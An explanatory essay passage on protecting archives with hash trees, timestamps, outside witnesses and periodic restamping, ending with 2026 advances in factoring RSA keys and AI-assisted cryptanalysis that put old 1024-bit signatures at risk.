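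To prove that the original page 3 was in the log, its owner needs three other hashes: 63 for page 4, 31 for pages 1 and 2, and 68 for the second half. A checker combines page 3's hash, 40, with 63 to get 61, then 31 with 61 to get 20, then 20 with 68 to get 36. Each hash added to the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof in a tree of *N* records takes about log₂ *N* hashes: 3 for eight records, 20 for a million, and 27 for the 80 million pages of Guatemala's police archive. Those 27 hashes fit in less than a kilobyte.

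The owner of page 3 doesn't need the other seven pages, so her proof still works if someone burns them. She also doesn't have to show them to anyone, which matters when they name protected witnesses.

An archive can also use a tree to prove that it has only added records. Suppose the log had four pages yesterday, with a root of 20, and has eight today, with a root of 36. If the archive supplies the value 68, anyone can combine it with yesterday's 20 and get 36, which proves that the first four pages are unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, calls this a consistency proof and gives rules for trees of any size.

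### Whom users have to trust

| System | What it does | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public certificate logs | List the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | Log operators, not to show different lists to different people |
| OpenTimestamps | Puts the root of a tree of hashes into a Bitcoin transaction | The majority of Bitcoin's computing power |
| Estonia's registry logs | Stamp the record of who viewed or changed an entry | The officials who run the registry, to log each action truthfully |
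| C2PA cameras | Sign a photograph when someone takes it | The camera maker, to protect the signing keys |
| LOCKSS | Lets libraries compare their full copies of the same work | Most of the participating libraries |

Certificate logs are a response to attacks like one in 2011, when a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created a false one for Google. Someone used it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. Browsers such as Chrome now reject new certificates that come without proof of submission to public logs. The logs let Google see that a false certificate exists, but they don't stop a company from issuing one.

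OpenTimestamps is a free service that the programmer Peter Todd launched in 2016. Its servers collect hashes from users, combine them into a tree and write the root into Bitcoin's public ledger, which thousands of computers store. The user keeps a small proof file, which protects her if the service closes, as some services do. Meneghetti, Quintavalle and colleagues (2019) noted in *Two-tier Blockchain Timestamped Notarization with Incremental Security* that BTProof, another Bitcoin timestamping service, was no longer available.

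A few groups coordinate most of Bitcoin's computing power, so a majority could collude. *Stampery Blockchain Timestamping Architecture (BTA)* (2017), a paper from a company that sold blockchain timestamps, overstates its case when it argues that participants' interests differ too much for this ever to happen. But to change a five-year-old stamp, the groups would have to redo five years of the network's work, and everyone with a copy of the ledger would see it. Bitcoin's clock is a bigger practical limit, because it can be wrong by an hour or two.

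In Guatemala's 2023 election, a local company used OpenTimestamps to timestamp scans of the tally sheets. Prosecutors trying to overturn the result later seized the original sheets, but they could not have replaced the scans with altered ones without being detected. Protests and foreign pressure probably did more to help the winner, Bernardo Arévalo, take office, but the timestamps removed one way of disputing the count.

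Estonia uses a system from Guardtime to protect the logs of several state registries. The system combines hashes into a new tree every second, and Guardtime regularly prints a hash in newspapers, including the *Financial Times*. A clerk who looks up a neighbour's medical file can't later delete the log entry without creating a mismatch with the recorded hashes. Estonia also keeps copies of important registries on servers in Luxembourg, which has agreed to treat them like an embassy. These copies would survive an invasion, but they are not independent of Estonia's own government, which controls them.

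C2PA is a standard from a group of technology and media companies for attaching signed information about a file's origin. A camera that supports it signs each picture with an internal key. In September 2025, a photographer found that he could make a Nikon camera sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. Even a camera without this flaw can sign a genuine photograph of a fake picture on a screen. A signature can also help police trace a photograph to the camera's owner, so someone like Caesar might be safer without one.

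LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", began at Stanford University in 1999. Participating libraries each hold a full copy of a journal and regularly ask one another to hash it together with a new random number. The new number prevents a library that has lost its copy from reusing an old answer. A library whose copy differs from most of the others gets a replacement. Unlike the other four systems, LOCKSS preserves the documents themselves. But if the ruler controls most of the libraries, the comparison could favour a false copy.

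### Different logs for different people

An operator can keep two versions of a log, each with a valid tree. He might give foreign investigators the log with root 36 and local judges the one with root 67. The proofs in each version check out, so neither group notices anything wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each certificate log as a trusted party unless they have some other protection.

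The two groups can catch the operator by comparing roots, because one log cannot have two roots for the same eight pages. Printing the root in a newspaper makes this easy, since readers everywhere see the same number. Haber and Stornetta later wrote in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that their method's security depends on certain hash values staying reliably available. A ruler who controls the only newspaper and the only library could undermine that availability.

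Outside witnesses do the comparison automatically. Each witness stores the last root it saw, requests a consistency proof from the log when a new root arrives, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any root without enough signatures. Suppose there are ten witnesses and readers require seven signatures. Two conflicting roots need 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses must have signed both. If no more than three of the ten are dishonest, the operator can't get two versions accepted. But ten witnesses in one country may all have to obey the same order, so some should be abroad.

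Hashing does little to protect an archive that has no outside witness. A ruler who holds every copy of the log could falsify an entry and rebuild the whole hash tree. For 80 million records, that requires about 160 million hash calculations, which would take under three minutes at a million a second.

### False certificates with valid stamps

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. If the prison had stamped the mechanic's death certificate on the day the doctor signed it, the stamp would prove only that the authorities had claimed heart failure from the start. That could still be useful, because they couldn't change the recorded cause of death after the sister's photographs appeared.

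A timestamp also doesn't prove that a file is new. Someone can stamp a ten-year-old photograph today and present it as today's. A provably recent picture has to include something nobody could have known earlier, which is why kidnappers photograph hostages with the day's newspaper. A forger can stamp several contradictory documents on the same day and later reveal only the one that suits him, so a court should ask what else the same person stamped.

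Timestamps are most useful against forgeries made after the real records were stamped. If the University of Texas had published a root for its Guatemalan scans in 2011, nobody could now pass off AI-generated pages as part of that collection, because no one could produce a proof linking them to the old root. This would be true however many fakes a government published and however good they looked.

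Timestamps do nothing for records that nobody stamped, such as a log that the police kept only on their own server. They also can't prevent deletion, and nobody can rebuild a deleted file from its hash. The hash may still prove that a file is missing, and it can authenticate a copy that turns up later. Timestamped records therefore also need copies held by several independent parties, since only the copies improve a record's chance of survival.

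### Why old stamps need new ones

Digital signatures get weaker as computers and mathematical methods improve. Suppose an archive signed a page in 2005 with a short RSA key, and a forger factors the key in 2030. He can then sign a false page dated 2005, and both the genuine page and the false one will pass the signature check. If the archive had timestamped the genuine page again in 2020 with a stronger method, only that page would have proof that it existed before the forger broke the key.

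The ageing of cryptographic methods is a much bigger problem for archives than for banks. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that breaking a timestamping method puts every earlier stamp in doubt, whereas past bank transfers remain valid even if someone later breaks the method that authenticated them.

Their first solution, suggested in 1991, was to stamp the old certificate with a new method. This was a mistake because the certificate contains only the document's hash. If the hash function fails, a forger may be able to produce another document with the same hash, and the renewed certificate would fit both. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later by stamping the document and the certificate together.

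Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an internet standard also known as RFC 4998, distinguish two kinds of renewal:

- In *timestamp renewal*, the archive stamps only the old stamp. This is enough if the signature method is getting weak but the hash function is still sound.
- In *hash-tree renewal*, the archive rereads every document and stamps it again together with its earlier stamps. This is necessary when the hash function itself is getting weak.

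Hash-tree renewal takes longer but is manageable. If each of 80 million scanned pages takes up one megabyte, a computer that reads 200 megabytes a second can read them all in a little under five days. Knowing when to renew is harder, because renewal has to happen before the old method fails. The standard leaves it to the archive to follow the research. Its example expiry dates are 1998 for 768-bit RSA keys and 2008 for 1024-bit keys.

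An archive may also find out too late that a method was already broken. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend at least two separate sets of timestamps, with different hash functions, signature methods and stamping authorities, so that if one set fails without warning, the other remains valid.

A hostile government can undermine a timestamped archive through neglect. It could cut the archive's staff, as Guatemala's government did, and let the timestamps expire, so that they no longer help distinguish genuine pages from forged ones. A foreign university with a full copy can restamp the documents itself, but someone who kept only the hashes can't carry out hash-tree renewal, because it requires the documents.

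### The findings of 2026

In September 2026, the public record for factoring RSA numbers fell twice in 16 days (Ivezic 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The second number, RSA-896, has 896 bits, or 270 digits. Weis, who works at Anthropic, published its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026). He found them with Anthropic's AI model Claude, which helped him adapt existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), so roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at once.

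The work needed to factor a number *n* with the best published general method grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

By this formula, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or about 900 GPU-years. An organization with 10,000 similar processors could do that in about a month. A 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, so this method does not threaten it. An archive whose only proof is a 1024-bit signature from the 1990s should assume that a government could forge that signature.

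Other work has weakened old keys further. In November 2026, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had reduced the resources needed to forge 1024-bit signatures. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, described an attack within reach of governments, though not yet very practical. "Textbook" RSA is the bare calculation without the extra steps that most real systems add, as in the example with 22.

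On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, so archivists can't tell from the announcement whether their timestamps are at risk.

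They also said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These standards use different mathematics, which NIST chose to resist future quantum computers. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies had urged everyone to adopt the standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

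According to the two companies, the weaknesses have always existed, so someone else could have found them earlier and kept quiet. Gondrom and colleagues recommended two sets of stamps for this situation. Without waiting for the names of the algorithms, archivists can list the methods their stamps use, restamp the documents with a post-quantum method, and print the new root somewhere many people will keep it. The printed root doesn't depend on a signature, so it stays useful as long as the hash function does.

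Newer methods can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working system was at risk, but an archive that had relied on HAWK alone would have had to timestamp all its records again.
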